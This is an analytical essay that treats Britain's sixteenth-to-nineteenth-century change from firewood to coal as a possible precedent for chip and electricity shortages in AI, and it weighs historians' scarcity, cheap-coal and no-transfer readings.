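# Britain's change from wood to coal as a precedent for chip and power shortages in AI

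## Britain's change of fuel and the inputs that AI runs on

Between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries, Britain replaced wood with coal as its main fuel, long before most of the world did. An old account, the wood-shortage thesis, holds that the country ran short of wood, had to adopt coal, and made a series of inventions while learning to use it. The historian John Nef (1977) attributed the change to "a crisis of deforestation". Most historians now reject the claim that wood was generally exhausted, but the thesis appeals to people who worry about shortages today because it holds that scarcity drives progress.

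Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) depend on advanced chips and electricity, both of which are hard to get in late 2026. A shortage of either could speed up the move to substitutes, slow AI down, or shift the work to places where chips and power are easier to get. Whether Britain's change from wood to coal helps predict which of these will happen depends on what actually happened to the two fuels, and on how closely chips and electricity resemble firewood.

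### Wood and coal from 1560 to 1800

Historians can follow coal in England and Wales through commercial and customs records, but nobody counted firewood. Paul Warde's *The rise of coal* reports that researchers at Cambridge instead estimated how much wood the land could supply each year without running down the stock. They based the estimate on the area and yield of woodland, the length of hedgerow that people cut for fuel, and the pollards (trees whose branches people lop every few years and leave to regrow). By this estimate, the supply of wood grew by around 0.1% a year as coal spread and peaked in the middle of the eighteenth century.

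Coal output grew at well over 1% a year, and possibly at 3% during the reign of James I (1603–25). A quantity growing at 0.1% a year doubles in about 700 years, at 1% in about 70, and at 3% in about 23. Once the two growth rates had settled, coal was very likely to overtake firewood, and it did so in the 1660s and 1670s. By 1760 people used two and a half times as much coal as wood, and by 1800 around ten times as much. About a tenth of the country was wooded. Warde reckons that replacing the coal used in 1800 with firewood would have meant planting all of England with trees and managing every acre for fuel.

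The ratio of coal to wood rose by about 1% a year between 1670 and 1760, and by roughly 3.5% a year over the next forty years. The large increases in the quantity of coal came in the late eighteenth century and after, but Britain stopped being mainly a wood-burning country earlier.

By 1760, a common date for the start of the Industrial Revolution, coal already supplied nearly two-thirds of the energy used in England and Wales. The economic historian Robert Allen (2013), in *Energy Transitions in History*, puts its share at 10% in 1560, 35% in 1660, 64% in 1760 and 93% in 1860. Popular accounts often miss this early growth because the memorable images come from the eighteenth century. The chapter *Wood to coal*, for instance, connects coal with the steam pumps that drained flooded mines and with the canals that Josiah Wedgwood wanted for his pottery.

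Steam power and the smelting of iron with coke came late in Britain's change to coal. Even in 1800, steam engines used only about a tenth of England's coal, according to an estimate in *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels*, a Soft Machines blog essay which argues that heat for industry mattered well before mechanical power did. For most of the eighteenth century, steam engines mainly pumped water out of mines, so they were more a result of a large coal industry than a cause of it. *Energy transitions in Europe* (Kander, Malanima and Warde, 2008) dates the general use of steam engines to the 1830s and describes about 1830 to 1870 as a second transition within the age of coal, when railways spread, energy became much cheaper, and coal use per head rose steeply.

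### Why the dates differ

Some estimates put the crossover before the 1660s. Kander and two colleagues, one of them Warde, have coal ahead of wood as a source of heat by the 1620s, with the key period between 1560 and 1620. A plot in Soft Machines of estimates by the historian E. A. Wrigley also shows a crossover early in the seventeenth century. Respectable estimates therefore differ by some forty or fifty years.

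Firewood use is hard to measure because no country collected national statistics on it before the twentieth century (Warde 2019, *Firewood consumption and energy transition*). Many households gathered their own, much of the rest changed hands in informal markets, and hardly anyone taxed it outside the towns. Warde estimates a plausible range for England and Wales and warns against reading it as an exact figure. Historians also have to convert the volume of wood into heat, and the heat content depends on the species and how dry the wood was. For Sweden, Kander and colleagues try two values, 6.9 and 8.97 gigajoules per solid cubic metre, a difference of 30%.

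A difference of that size matters a good deal when one fuel overtakes another slowly. If coal grows 1 to 1.6 percentage points a year faster than wood, raising the estimate of heat from wood by 30% delays the date when coal overtakes wood by sixteen to twenty-six years. The Swedish values may not fit English coppice wood, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that ordinary uncertainty about firewood could account for a fair part of the disagreement.

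Sources also measure coal against different totals. Allen's shares are of all energy, and Kander and colleagues count the food that people ate and the fodder that working animals ate as well as fuel. Coal had to grow for longer to reach half of these larger totals than to overtake firewood alone. Kander and colleagues say it had reached half by the beginning of the eighteenth century, while *The iron industry energy transition* puts the 50% mark in the middle of that century, with the United States following shortly before 1900 and Western Europe in the 1930s. Differences in geographic coverage and gaps in the data also make the figures harder to compare. Before 1883, the National Infrastructure Commission's *Historical energy data final report* mostly covers Great Britain, including Scotland, whereas Warde covers England and Wales. The report fills missing years by drawing a straight line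 between known values.

All of these estimates place the main switch between 1560 and 1700, and the rest of the argument relies on that dating. But the national figures hide regional differences, which matter more than an error of a few decades. By the second half of the seventeenth century, Warde writes, places with good transport from a coalfield burned mostly coal, while places beyond the reach of waterways and decent roads still burned wood. This pattern changed little until the canals were built. After 1685, coal's share kept rising largely because population and industry grew faster in the districts that already burned it, and less because people switched from wood.

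### What people burned, and what for

Most firewood came from young growth. Woodmen cut coppice woodland on a regular cycle, and because the stumps sprout again, a well-kept coppice yields fuel indefinitely. Few people wanted to saw up large trunks for the fire, and large trunks were worth more as building timber. In many districts people also burned peat or turves (dried clods of earth full of roots).

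A ton of perfectly dry firewood holds about as much heat as a ton of coal. In practice, firewood was damp, took months to dry, and stacked badly, so a wagonload contained a lot of water and air. Coal needed no drying and packed tightly, and miners could cut it for most of the year. These differences affected transport costs as much as production costs, and over any distance transport made up most of the price of either fuel.

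Allen calls residential heating and cooking the biggest single use of energy in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Visualizing Energy's *The price of household heating in England, 1300-2000*, which presents data from the energy historian Roger Fouquet, dates households' move from wood to coal to the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when coal cost about half as much as wood. Allen dates it to the seventeenth and eighteenth. Some of this household demand came from industry, because textile workers sat working at home all year and needed a warm room. Cheap coal therefore helped the cloth trade long before there were mechanised factories.

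Other trades needed fuel for heat. Brewers used it for boiling and for drying malt, salt makers for evaporating brine, and lime burners for baking limestone into lime for mortar and for treating acid soils. Making glass, bricks, tiles, pottery, soap, and the alum and iron sulphate used in textiles also took large amounts of fuel, as did the forges of Sheffield and the West Midlands. By the end of the seventeenth century, most of these industries were burning coal and growing fast.

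Iron smelters could not use raw coal as salt makers did, because coal contains sulphur, which passes into the iron and makes it brittle. Salt makers could ignore the sulphur because a metal pan separated the fire from the brine. In a blast furnace the fuel is mixed with the ore, where it supplies heat and its carbon strips the oxygen from the ore to leave metal. Smelters traditionally used charcoal, which is wood baked with little air until mostly carbon remains. To replace it they needed coke, which is coal baked with little air to drive off the impurities. Maltsters, whose grain picked up the taste of smoke, used coke first, and some metal trades could not do without charcoal until late in the eighteenth century. A trade in which the fuel touched the product could therefore wait a very long time to switch to coal.

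### What frontier AI runs on

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable of its day. It is a neural network, made up of a very large set of numbers called parameters. A computer combines these with the user's input to produce an answer. Developers use computing capacity, or compute, to train the model by adjusting its parameters over huge quantities of data, to test ideas for the next model, and to answer users' questions with the finished one.

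Training a frontier model can take tens of thousands of specialised processors running for weeks or months, according to *What is the AI compute crunch*, a Scientific American interview with Lennart Heim, who formerly led research on compute at the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology. The compute needed to serve users grows with both their number and how heavily each one uses the model, so ten times as many users, each using it ten times as heavily, need close to a hundred times the compute. With most earlier software, a heavy user cost the provider little more than a light one. Heim also mentions reports that something like 60% of compute goes to research and development. A developer short of compute therefore has to choose between serving customers and running experiments.

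Running a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. An AI chip, such as one of Nvidia's data-centre processors, does thousands of the individual multiplications at once, far more than a general-purpose processor can. Factories called fabs etch the chips' circuits onto silicon wafers. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and only a handful of companies can build the kind of fab needed.

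An AI chip is of little use without memory beside it. The parameters of a large model do not fit on the processor, so memory chips hold them and send them across during the calculation. If the memory delivers data too slowly, the processor sits idle, however fast it is. Manufacturers therefore stack memory chips in layers and place the stacks right next to the processor. In a step called packaging, they mount the processor and the memory stacks on a common base with extremely fine wiring between them. Without this step, a finished processor cannot do the work that buyers want from it.

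Data centres house the chips. Fast networks link thousands of processors so that they can train a single model together, and cooling equipment removes the heat. All of this runs on electricity. In July 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, projected that the US AI sector would need at least 50 gigawatts of electric capacity by 2028, roughly the output of fifty large nuclear reactors. A data centre either gets its power through a grid connection, which is both the physical link to the public network and the permission to draw from it, or makes its own with on-site generation such as gas turbines.

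Coal could replace wood in the hearth, but AI needs both chips and electricity, so more of one does not make up for a lack of the other. In a chip shortage, the counterpart to coal would be another way of getting the same AI work done, for instance older or different chips, or better algorithmic efficiency, which means more capability from the same compute. For a missing grid connection, the obvious counterpart is on-site generation.

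### Measuring how far one input replaces another

Economists describe how readily users swap one input for another with the elasticity of substitution, usually written $\sigma$. The most common way to work with it is the constant-elasticity formula:

$$Y = \left[\,aA^{\rho} + (1-a)B^{\rho}\,\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

Here $Y$ is output, $A$ and $B$ are the quantities of two inputs, $a$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that reflects how important $A$ is, and $\rho$ is a number below 1 (and other than 0) that fixes how easily one replaces the other. A producer who wants a given output at the lowest cost adjusts the mix until the last pound spent on each input adds the same amount of output. Working that condition through gives the ratio in which the producer uses them, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the prices:

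$$\frac{A}{B} = \left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)^{\sigma}\left(\frac{p_A}{p_B}\right)^{-\sigma}$$

The weights do not change when prices do, so if the price of $A$ doubles relative to $B$, the ratio $A/B$ is multiplied by $2^{-\sigma}$. The ratio falls to about 71% of its original value with an elasticity of 0.5, and to 12.5% with an elasticity of 3.

Suppose the relative price of the scarce input doubles. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, producers cut back by proportionally less than the price has risen, so spending on that input rises by about 41% relative to spending on the other. At an elasticity of 3, relative spending falls to a quarter of its earlier level. At 1, the higher price and the reduced use cancel out. Below 1, the scarce input takes a growing share of spending, and above 1 its share shrinks as buyers switch to the other input.

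When the elasticity is low, adding more of one input can raise output only so far while the other stays scarce. Suppose the two inputs have equal weights and start at one unit each, and $B$ grows while $A$ stays fixed. With an elasticity of 0.5, output can never pass twice its starting level, whereas with an elasticity of 3 it can grow without limit. If the elasticity between scarce chips and their best substitutes is low, money spent on the substitutes will soon bring little further progress. If it is high, the shortage will be closer to an inconvenience than a hard limit.

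The formula's weakness here is its assumption that the elasticity is constant. Allen notes that coal and wood cost about the same per unit of heat in London through the Middle Ages, yet almost nobody except lime burners and blacksmiths wanted coal. Its fumes would have made a house with an open hearth unbearable, and the fire might not have stayed alight. Once wood cost about twice as much as coal for the same heat, builders had a reason to experiment, and over many years they developed the grates, enclosed fireplaces and narrow chimneys that let households burn coal in comfort. An elasticity measured in London in 1500 would have been low, and would have greatly understated how easily households could replace wood with coal by 1700.

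## Three readings of the change, and what each predicts for AI

London households took up coal once wood cost about twice as much for the same heat. Wood could have reached that relative price because it became expensive or because coal became cheap, and the lesson for other industries depends on which happened. If expensive wood drove the change, shortages may bring out substitutes elsewhere too. If cheap coal drove it, a shortage may simply persist where there is no cheap substitute available.

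On the scarcity reading, expensive or unavailable wood drove the change, and shortages drive substitution in general. On the cheap-coal reading, coal spread because it was cheap and plentiful near mines and water, whether or not wood was short. On the no-transfer reading, the episode is a poor guide to chips and power, whatever caused it. Hardly any of the historians had AI in mind, so the implications for AI have to be inferred from their arguments.

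### The scarcity reading

In *An Early Energy Crisis and Its Consequences*, Nef (1977) argues that the English turned to coal because wood had become too expensive. England and Wales had about three million people in the early 1530s and nearly twice that by the 1690s, while London grew from some 60,000 to about 530,000. The growing population needed more wood for houses, carts, ships and fires, while farmers were clearing woodland. Between 1550 and 1640, by Nef's account, the price of wood rose much faster than that of any other common commodity. People had known about coal for centuries but had mostly avoided it because it stank and wood seemed endless. In 1540 the Italian metallurgist Vannoccio Biringuccio thought that miners would exhaust their ores before foresters ran out of wood to smelt them. Within a few decades the English were turning to coal.

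Nef then argues that switching to coal forced people to invent. Coal smoke spoiled most goods previously made over an open wood fire, so few trades could switch without rebuilding their equipment. From about 1610 glassmakers used a reverberatory furnace, in which an arched roof reflects heat down onto the material, and put the sand and potash in clay crucibles to keep the fumes out. In the 1680s smelters adapted the same kind of furnace to lead, copper and tin. The need to drain flooded coal mines did much to bring about Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712. The switch also made Britain less dependent on imports. England imported two-thirds of its salt in the early sixteenth century, but by the end of the seventeenth Britain made nearly all its own by boiling brine over coal.

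Nef did not think that a shortage alone was enough. Craftsmen in Song China burned coal in the tenth and eleventh centuries without starting an industrial revolution, and he ranked the scientific revolution above coal as a cause of the mechanised age. He did believe that the pattern could repeat, and people were using the episode to make predictions long before anyone worried about chips. *Energy, history, and the humanities* (Turnbull 2021), a study of Nef and two other historians of energy, cites a passage in Nef's 1932 book on the coal industry that compares Elizabethan England with his own day, when expensive coal was pushing people towards oil and water power. Nef's 1977 article appeared during another energy crisis. That same year President Jimmy Carter told Americans on television that people had changed fuels twice before, from wood to coal and from coal to oil, and called for a third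 change. The historian Alan Dyer also began his account of the Tudor shortage, in *Wood and Coal*, by comparing it to the fuel crisis of his own time.

Nef's critics mostly accept that wood was expensive in some places, but deny that the whole country was short of it. The economist Brinley Thomas later defended the thesis by changing its dates. He placed a first energy crisis between the 1630s and the 1680s, blamed it mainly on Oliver Cromwell's naval building, and thought Baltic imports ended it. Timber and charcoal iron were then abundant for about seventy years, except when trade with Sweden stopped in 1717–19. He dated the decisive shortage to 1750–1790, when the population was growing very fast. The cost of importing bar iron from Scandinavia almost doubled from the 1740s to the 1790s, and Thomas thought neither the economy nor national defence could bear near-total dependence on foreign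 suppliers. Henry Cort's puddling process of 1784, which turned pig iron into wrought iron in a coal-fired reverberatory furnace, did much to end the shortage.

This version explains, at most, how the iron trade gave up charcoal. It cannot explain why Britain began to burn coal, since coal was already the country's main fuel well before 1750. But it fits chips better than Nef's version does. One industry depended on an input with no ready substitute, much of the supply came from abroad, and the government had military reasons to dislike that. Thomas's chronology also offers little hope of quick results. Britain met the first shortage by importing more, and the furnaces that helped to end the second had already existed for well over a century.

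John Villasenor makes the scarcity argument for chips, without mentioning wood or coal, in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025). The United States restricts the sale or use of advanced chips abroad to slow Chinese AI, but Villasenor thinks these export controls may be speeding it up, because "scarcity fosters innovation". A company that can keep adding chips has little reason to use them efficiently, while engineers who can't add more have to look for cheaper ways to train a model. His example is the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and his argument is conditional on the low training costs it reported being accurate. He also expects China to make its own leading chips eventually, when it would have both plenty of compute and the efficient methods it learned during the shortage.

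The mechanism could plausibly change what engineers work on without helping them get ahead faster. Working on saving compute leaves them less time for other work, and once they publish a method, rivals with more chips can use it too. To show that the controls sped up Chinese AI, we would have to compare it with how it would have developed if China could buy chips freely, which nobody can observe.

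Two researchers at Forethought, an institute that studies the consequences of advanced AI, make a broader form of the claim. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, imagine robots that build more robots, and guess in a footnote that raw materials would not hold them up. Resource bottlenecks, they write, "have never capped GDP growth", because producers got round them through efficiency, substitution and better mining. They present the paper as a rough note and say the point needs more research.

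It's hard to see what evidence could have counted against this claim. World output is still growing, so nothing has capped it permanently. The claim would hold even if a shortage had halved the growth rate for a century, and scarce land did something like that for most of history, keeping most people close to subsistence. GDP also covers every industry, so it can keep growing when a shortage ruins one of them. A column in The Fayette County Record, a local American newspaper, makes a similarly reassuring argument from railways and the early internet, whose builders overcame their bottlenecks. But people remember those booms because they succeeded, so a fair test would also include technologies that stalled because they lacked something they needed.

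The newest version, Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), uses better data, from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder calculates that if machines did all the labour, physical output could double roughly every year. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even large rises in the cost of minerals would hardly slow this growth. He thinks oil is the only resource that would run seriously short. If the economy burned no fossil fuels, output would double in closer to two years. Electricity would grow more slowly at first, taking about four years to double. But Binder assumes AI that can already do human cognitive work, so we can learn little from his calculations about whether a shortage of chips or power could delay the arrival of such AI.

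In *On the Practical Limits of Substitution*, the physicist Robert Ayres makes a criticism that applies to all of these writers. He argues that economists assume people can get round every barrier, mostly because the assumption is convenient. Lighting makes this assumption look natural, because candles gave way to oil lamps, gaslight, electric bulbs and LEDs. Anyone who generalises from lighting, or from firewood, has picked a case in which a substitute existed.

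If the scarcity reading is right, a chip shortage should slow AI for a while and then redirect invention towards methods that need fewer chips, or different ones. Grid connection delays should likewise push developers to generate their own power on site. Invention should be greatest where the input is scarcest. In Tudor and Stuart England that was London, where builders developed the coal-burning house, and for chips today it would be China.

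### The cheap-coal reading

Paul Warde, writing for Campop (2025), the Cambridge group that studies the history of population, calls it a persistent myth that societies move through a series of fuels, changing only when they have destroyed their current source. Sixteenth-century English writers complained about ruined woods, but so did writers all over Europe, and most of Europe went on burning wood for much longer. The complaints therefore cannot by themselves explain why England changed early. According to Turnbull, Warde thinks timber crises were often a matter of attitude, and people frequently announced them where there was no physical shortage.

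Britain had coal close to navigable water, and a load of coal carried more heat than a load of damp wood. Woodland yields only so much fuel a year, whereas mine owners could raise more coal by sinking more shafts. *Directed Technical Change and the British Industrial Revolution* (Pezzey, Stern and Lu, 2017) builds this difference into a growth model by fixing the quantity of wood and the price of coal. With supplies like those, wood's share of an economy's fuel can fall even if the economy never uses less wood.

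Household fuel prices fit this account reasonably well. Visualizing Energy shows that the move to coal lowered the average price households paid for fuel, whereas a shortage usually raises prices. The cost of heating a room fell by less than the price of fuel, because the fireplaces that carried off coal smoke wasted more heat than the open hearths they replaced. Households accepted the less efficient fireplaces because the fuel was so cheap.

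Robert Allen belongs partly to both camps. In his account of London homes, wood became expensive enough relative to coal to make switching worthwhile, which is close to Nef's view. But he also used price data to reject the idea that a timber shortage held back the whole country, and treated London as an "urban bottleneck". These positions are compatible because firewood can be expensive in a city that has outgrown its nearby woods, even while woodland elsewhere produces plenty that costs too much to transport.

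His better-known argument is about machines, and it turns on two prices. British wages were high by international standards, and coal on the coalfields was exceptionally cheap. Suppose that a machine saves $L$ days of work a year at a daily wage $w$, burns $F$ tons of coal at a price $p$, and costs $K$ a year to own. It pays only if

$$wL > pF + K$$

Suppose a machine saves 100 days of work a year, burns 50 tons of coal and costs another 30 a year. If the daily wage is 1.5 and coal costs 0.5 a ton, the machine saves 150 in wages and costs 55, so the owner gains 95. If the wage is 0.8 and coal costs 2, it saves 80 and costs 130, so the owner loses 50. Inventors have to make the same calculation, since nobody will spend years on a machine that few people can use at a profit. Allen claims that the steam engine and other coal-burning machines came from Britain because developing them was profitable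 there.

On this argument, the machines spread because engineers gradually cut the fuel that steam engines burned. If the machine in the example needs only 15 tons, the owner in the country with low wages and expensive coal now gains 20 a year, and that country can adopt a machine it did not invent.

Villasenor and Allen disagree about waste. Villasenor thinks plentiful compute makes engineers lazy. Early steam engines burned coal at a rate that would have been absurd almost anywhere but Britain, and Allen argues that Britain's tolerance of this waste kept them in use long enough for engineers to improve them. If the same holds for AI, the important inventions should come from people with enough compute to waste, and efficiency improvements should follow.

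Inference Magazine's *Getting AI datacentres in the UK* describes computing power as a "latent resource", comparable to the surface coal that the British had in the second half of the eighteenth century. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for sixty years, and AI researchers are looking for the combination of architecture, algorithms, data and training that turns this computing power into something useful. The steam engine did this for coal by reliably turning more coal into more motion, which engineers could use for many things.

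The history needs a correction, because by 1760 coal already heated most English homes and fired much of English industry. People had barely begun to use it to produce motion. This correction arguably improves the analogy, since computers were also doing a great deal of work before anyone used them to train large neural networks. The bigger difficulty is that chips are hard to get in late 2026. A resource can get cheaper for sixty years and still run short when demand jumps.

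*Getting AI datacentres in the UK*, which dates from about the end of 2024, is mostly about AI developers' shortage of electricity. It argues that Britain in particular has high industrial electricity prices and waits of up to fifteen years for a grid connection, and it proposes special zones with quicker planning approval for data centres and nuclear power. So compute is plentiful, and access to power decides who can use it, much as coal that was cheap at the pithead was no use to a village with bad roads.

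On the cheap-coal reading, the pace of AI depends mainly on how cheap compute and electricity get, and a shortage mostly slows progress. Substitutes will take over only if they are already nearly competitive. The AI industry should concentrate where power is cheap and builders can get permission to use it, as heavy industry concentrated near coal. The leading inventions should come from those places too, and poorer or more restricted places should adopt the technology once others have made it more efficient.

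### The no-transfer reading

The historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz, in *More and More and More*, thinks that new energy sources have added to the old ones rather than replacing them, as the usual story of energy transitions claims. People burn about two billion cubic metres of wood a year, three times as much as a century ago, and wood supplies twice as much energy as nuclear fission. More than nine-tenths of all the coal ever mined was mined after 1900. One fuel seems to push out another on a chart of shares, even though the quantities of nearly all of them have risen.

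Fressoz's explanation is that growth in one energy source increases the use of others. Coal miners held up the roofs of their tunnels with timber posts called pit props, and they needed more of them as they dug further, so mining more coal meant felling more trees. He argues that we cannot understand coal without the wood miners used to extract it. Railways also needed wooden sleepers. Steel and cement, both of which depend on coal, later made water turbines far more productive.

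Fressoz also traces the origin of the transition story. He argues that forecasters in the 1970s, including advocates of nuclear power, began to describe energy in terms of each source's changing share of the total, and that historians adopted their vocabulary. Writers who later turned to that history for lessons about leaving fossil fuels were therefore drawing on the forecasters' own framing. Fressoz considers analogies with past transitions misleading, but he says the lack of a real transition in the past does not make one impossible.

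His case is strongest for the world as a whole in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and it fits the British change less well. The supply of English firewood kept growing slowly while coal spread, which looks like addition, but coal had displaced wood in the hearth. His argument still yields a prediction for AI, though not the one people usually draw from the history of firewood. If new inputs usually add to old ones, developers who install gas turbines will probably keep queuing for grid connections, and those who find more efficient ways to train models will probably keep buying chips.

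A more direct objection is that trees grow in many places and belong to many owners, whereas only a handful of companies can make advanced AI chips and governments decide who may have them. When the United States considered letting the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 or more advanced Nvidia chips a year, the deliberations focused on where the chips would be, who would run them and what conditions would apply, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Electricity is also rationed by rule. PJM, which operates the power grid across a large part of the eastern United States, announced reforms under which it would cut off data centres without their own power supply before households in an emergency, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

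Rationing changes the incentive to find substitutes, on which the scarcity reading depends. When wood became expensive, everyone who burned it had a reason to try coal. An export control on AI chips gives excluded buyers a very strong reason to find a substitute and favoured buyers hardly any. Chip scarcity may therefore have several different effects, rather than the single effect it would have in one world market.

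But politics affected British coal more than this contrast suggests. Turnbull recounts that the Crown taxed coal shipments, restricted exports and broke up cartels, and that Henry VIII's seizure of the monasteries opened up coal-bearing Church land. In 1643, during the English Civil War, Royalists took Newcastle and kept its coal from Parliamentarian London for two years. Still, London brewers did not need a foreign government's licence to buy fuel, as some buyers of AI chips do.

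Wood and chips also run short in different ways. Trees can't be made to grow much faster, and the supply of firewood barely grew. Chip output can grow quickly, but demand has grown faster. Inference Magazine estimates that the compute used to train AI systems has grown about fivefold a year since 2017. This kind of shortage can end when companies build more factories, without anyone finding a substitute, so chips may be more like a coalfield with too few shafts than an exhausted wood. Scientific American describes the crunch of 2026 in similar terms, as a matter of factories, electrical transformers, chips and cables.

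Another objection is that AI runs on a single fuel. Compute Heat Rate's *The 100x Problem* argues that the Industrial Revolution spread its demand over dozens of sectors, several fuels and 150 years, while AI puts an extreme load on electricity alone. The objection is right about concentration but weaker on substitution, because developers can generate electricity from gas, uranium, sunlight or wind. The choice of fuel has moved from the user to the power station.

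The economic historian Joel Mokyr holds that ingenuity caused British growth, and that without coal the British would have found other sources of energy, including more water and wind power. If he is right, neither scarce wood nor cheap coal was the main cause, and a forecaster should look at who is inventing things. Turnbull notes that Mokyr did not explain what the alternatives would have been. Soft Machines replies that those who doubt coal's importance, such as Mokyr, look too late and focus too much on the steam engine, and so miss the industries that had been using coal for heat since the seventeenth century. The dates support this reply, since most of the switch to coal came before the inventions Mokyr has in mind.

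On the no-transfer reading, the pace of AI depends on how fast companies can build chip factories and power plants, and where it develops depends on licences, alliances and planning rules. Forecasting either means studying those things directly.

### Comparisons that give coal and wood other parts

Writers on AI who mention the British change often use it differently. In reading notes for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel likens coal to AI labour, and wood and charcoal to human labour. By his account, coal overtook wood and other plant fuels in about 1620, but fast growth began only in the mid-nineteenth century, largely because people did not yet know how to use so much energy. He notes that no one built the much larger blast furnaces properly suited to coal until around 1840. Countries that industrialised later could follow Britain's example and made the change much faster. The comparison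 leaves out chips and power, and its lesson is that people are slow to learn how to use an abundant new input.

An essay on an online forum about AI and economic growth argues that farmland limited the pre-industrial economy because food, fodder and fuel all came from it. Population, wages and capital grew quickly after 1750, so land rents should have soared if land had still been the limit, but they stayed nearly flat. The essay infers that coal and steam had let the economy grow without much more land, and suggests that AI might do the same for an economy now limited by labour. It cautions that labour's share of income has not fallen much in the 2020s, so the parallel may not have begun to apply. The historian E. A. Wrigley, whose work underlies much of this thinking about land, stresses in a VoxEU article that the best economists of the time had good reasons to think prolonged growth impossible.

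These comparisons cannot all guide the same forecast. *Getting AI datacentres in the UK* compares compute to coal, the cheap input waiting for a use. Anyone who worries about a chip shortage is comparing compute to wood. Patel compares labour to both. The choice of comparison largely determines the forecast, because a writer who compares something to coal is assuming it will be plentiful.

Hardly anyone has argued at length that the change from wood to coal shows how shortages of chips and power will affect AI. Villasenor relies on DeepSeek, and Davidson and Hadshar on the general record of economic growth. Experts on firewood have mostly written about climate and industrialisation. The strength of the precedent therefore depends on a few points of fact, on which the three readings differ.

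| Point at issue | Scarcity reading | Cheap-coal reading | No-transfer reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why Britain burned coal | Wood became dear or ran short | Coal was cheap to mine and move | Either way, the case differs too much from chips |
| What prompts invention | A missing input | A cheap input and dear labour | Ingenuity, institutions or policy |
| What happens to the old input | Users give it up | Its share shrinks as the new one grows | Its use often keeps growing |
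| Effect of a chip or power shortage on pace | A delay, then new methods | Slower progress unless a cheap substitute is at hand | Depends on factories, power plants and rules |
| Where AI advances | Where the shortage bites hardest | Where compute and power are cheapest | Where governments and suppliers allow it |

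## Whether Britain was running out of wood

The scarcity reading depends on wood having been scarce, which can mean at least three things. People may have cut trees faster than they regrew, until few were left. Wood may have been plentiful in the country as a whole but expensive in particular places because it cost so much to carry. Or the woods may have kept yielding about the same amount each year while a growing population wanted more. A complaint about expensive firewood fits all three, so historians can't tell from the complaint alone which one happened.

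### Complaints, statutes and the glass ban

People at the time believed that wood was running out. Nef found complaints of deforestation from every part of the kingdom, and the admiral Sir William Monson thought England's woods "utterly decayed". In 1543 Parliament required owners of coppice to leave twelve trees on every acre to grow into timber, according to the Historical Metallurgy Society's *The supply of fuel for post-medieval metal industries*. In 1558 it forbade ironmasters to make charcoal from large timber trees within fourteen miles of the sea or a navigable river. An act of 1581 barred them from using most of the wood within 22 miles of London, and another in 1585 limited new ironworks in Sussex, Surrey and Kent. In 1615 James I banned glassmakers from burning wood, arguing in his proclamation that the country would do better to go back to stone drinking cups and lattice windows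 than to lose its timber.

These laws are weak evidence of a national wood shortage. They protected trees near the coast, the rivers and the capital, where shipwrights and householders could reach them. The 1558 act also exempted Sussex and the Weald of Kent, part of the wooded district south of London where most English ironworks then stood. If Parliament had feared for the whole country's wood, it would probably have protected that district first.

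Much of the government's worry was about oak for warships. Melby (2012), in *Insatiable Shipyards*, a student paper on the navy's use of timber, reports that by the late eighteenth century the navy wanted 50,000 loads of oak a year, each of fifty cubic feet, when the whole country needed 218,000. A single ship of the line took about 4,000 mature oaks. An oak of that size takes a century or so to grow, while charcoal burners supplying the iron trade wanted coppice wood of eight to fourteen years' growth, so the navy could be short of oak while firewood was plentiful. Melby argues that shipwrights took great oaks faster than new ones matured, although he accepts that there may have been no general shortage of wood. *Forests and Woodlands*, an encyclopedia article, makes the broader point that users needed wood in many forms and could run short of one while others were abundant. Timber trees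 also compete with the coppice beneath them, and the Historical Metallurgy Society notes that growing heavy timber, the government's remedy, could raise the price of fuel.

Other complaints came from people who were competing for the same wood. Warde (2006), in *The fear of wood shortage and the reality of woodland in Europe*, attributes most of the early alarm to this competition, together with pressure from growing towns and industries and a new sense among governments that they ought to manage resources. Coppice owners, for example, put up banks, ditches and fences to keep out trespassers and the cattle and deer that ate the young shoots. A villager who had grazed a cow or gathered sticks there lost his supply and could truthfully complain of scarcity, even if the coppice now produced more fuel than before.

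The Crown, its courtiers and the ironmasters had a conflict of this kind in the Forest of Dean, in the west of England. State management was introduced there in 1653, and Hammersley, who wrote a thesis on the Dean iron industry, considered it the rational solution. After the Restoration, the Crown avoided the problem by abolishing its ironworks there in 1674. The woods did not improve, but ironmasters continued to get fuel from them.

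Some of the people who warned about wood stood to gain. A group of investors had held a patent for making glass with coal since 1611, so the ban of 1615 shut down their competitors. Sir Robert Mansell, another admiral, joined them that year and soon controlled English glassmaking. Claims made by people with something to gain can still be accurate. In the eighteenth century, ironmasters compiled lists of forges and their output to lobby Parliament about iron from the American colonies, so historians have doubted the lists. King, in *The Production of the Iron Industry*, checked them against ironworks' own accounts and found them generally reliable.

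### What historians have counted

Warde estimates that woodland covered about 15% of England and Wales in 1086, when the Domesday survey was made, and about 10% around 1800, which is a modest loss for seven centuries. He also reports that neglected woods were mostly badly managed ones, and that owners took better care of heavily used woods because they were worth more.

The woodland historian Oliver Rackham compared the recorded sizes of individual Suffolk woods in 1251, 1639 and 1988. Of five that Melby cites, three grew, one hardly changed, and Bonny Wood shrank from 180 acres to 126. But Rackham also thought that medieval surveyors measured woods too small, because surviving woods come out about 45% larger in modern surveys. If we raise the 1251 figures by 45%, the four smaller woods had a total of 74 acres in 1251 and 76 in 1988, while Bonny Wood lost more than half its area. The comparison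 also covers only woods that still existed in 1988, so it leaves out any that farmers had cleared completely. Rackham's acreages are therefore good evidence that a used wood could last for centuries, but only weak evidence of how much woodland disappeared.

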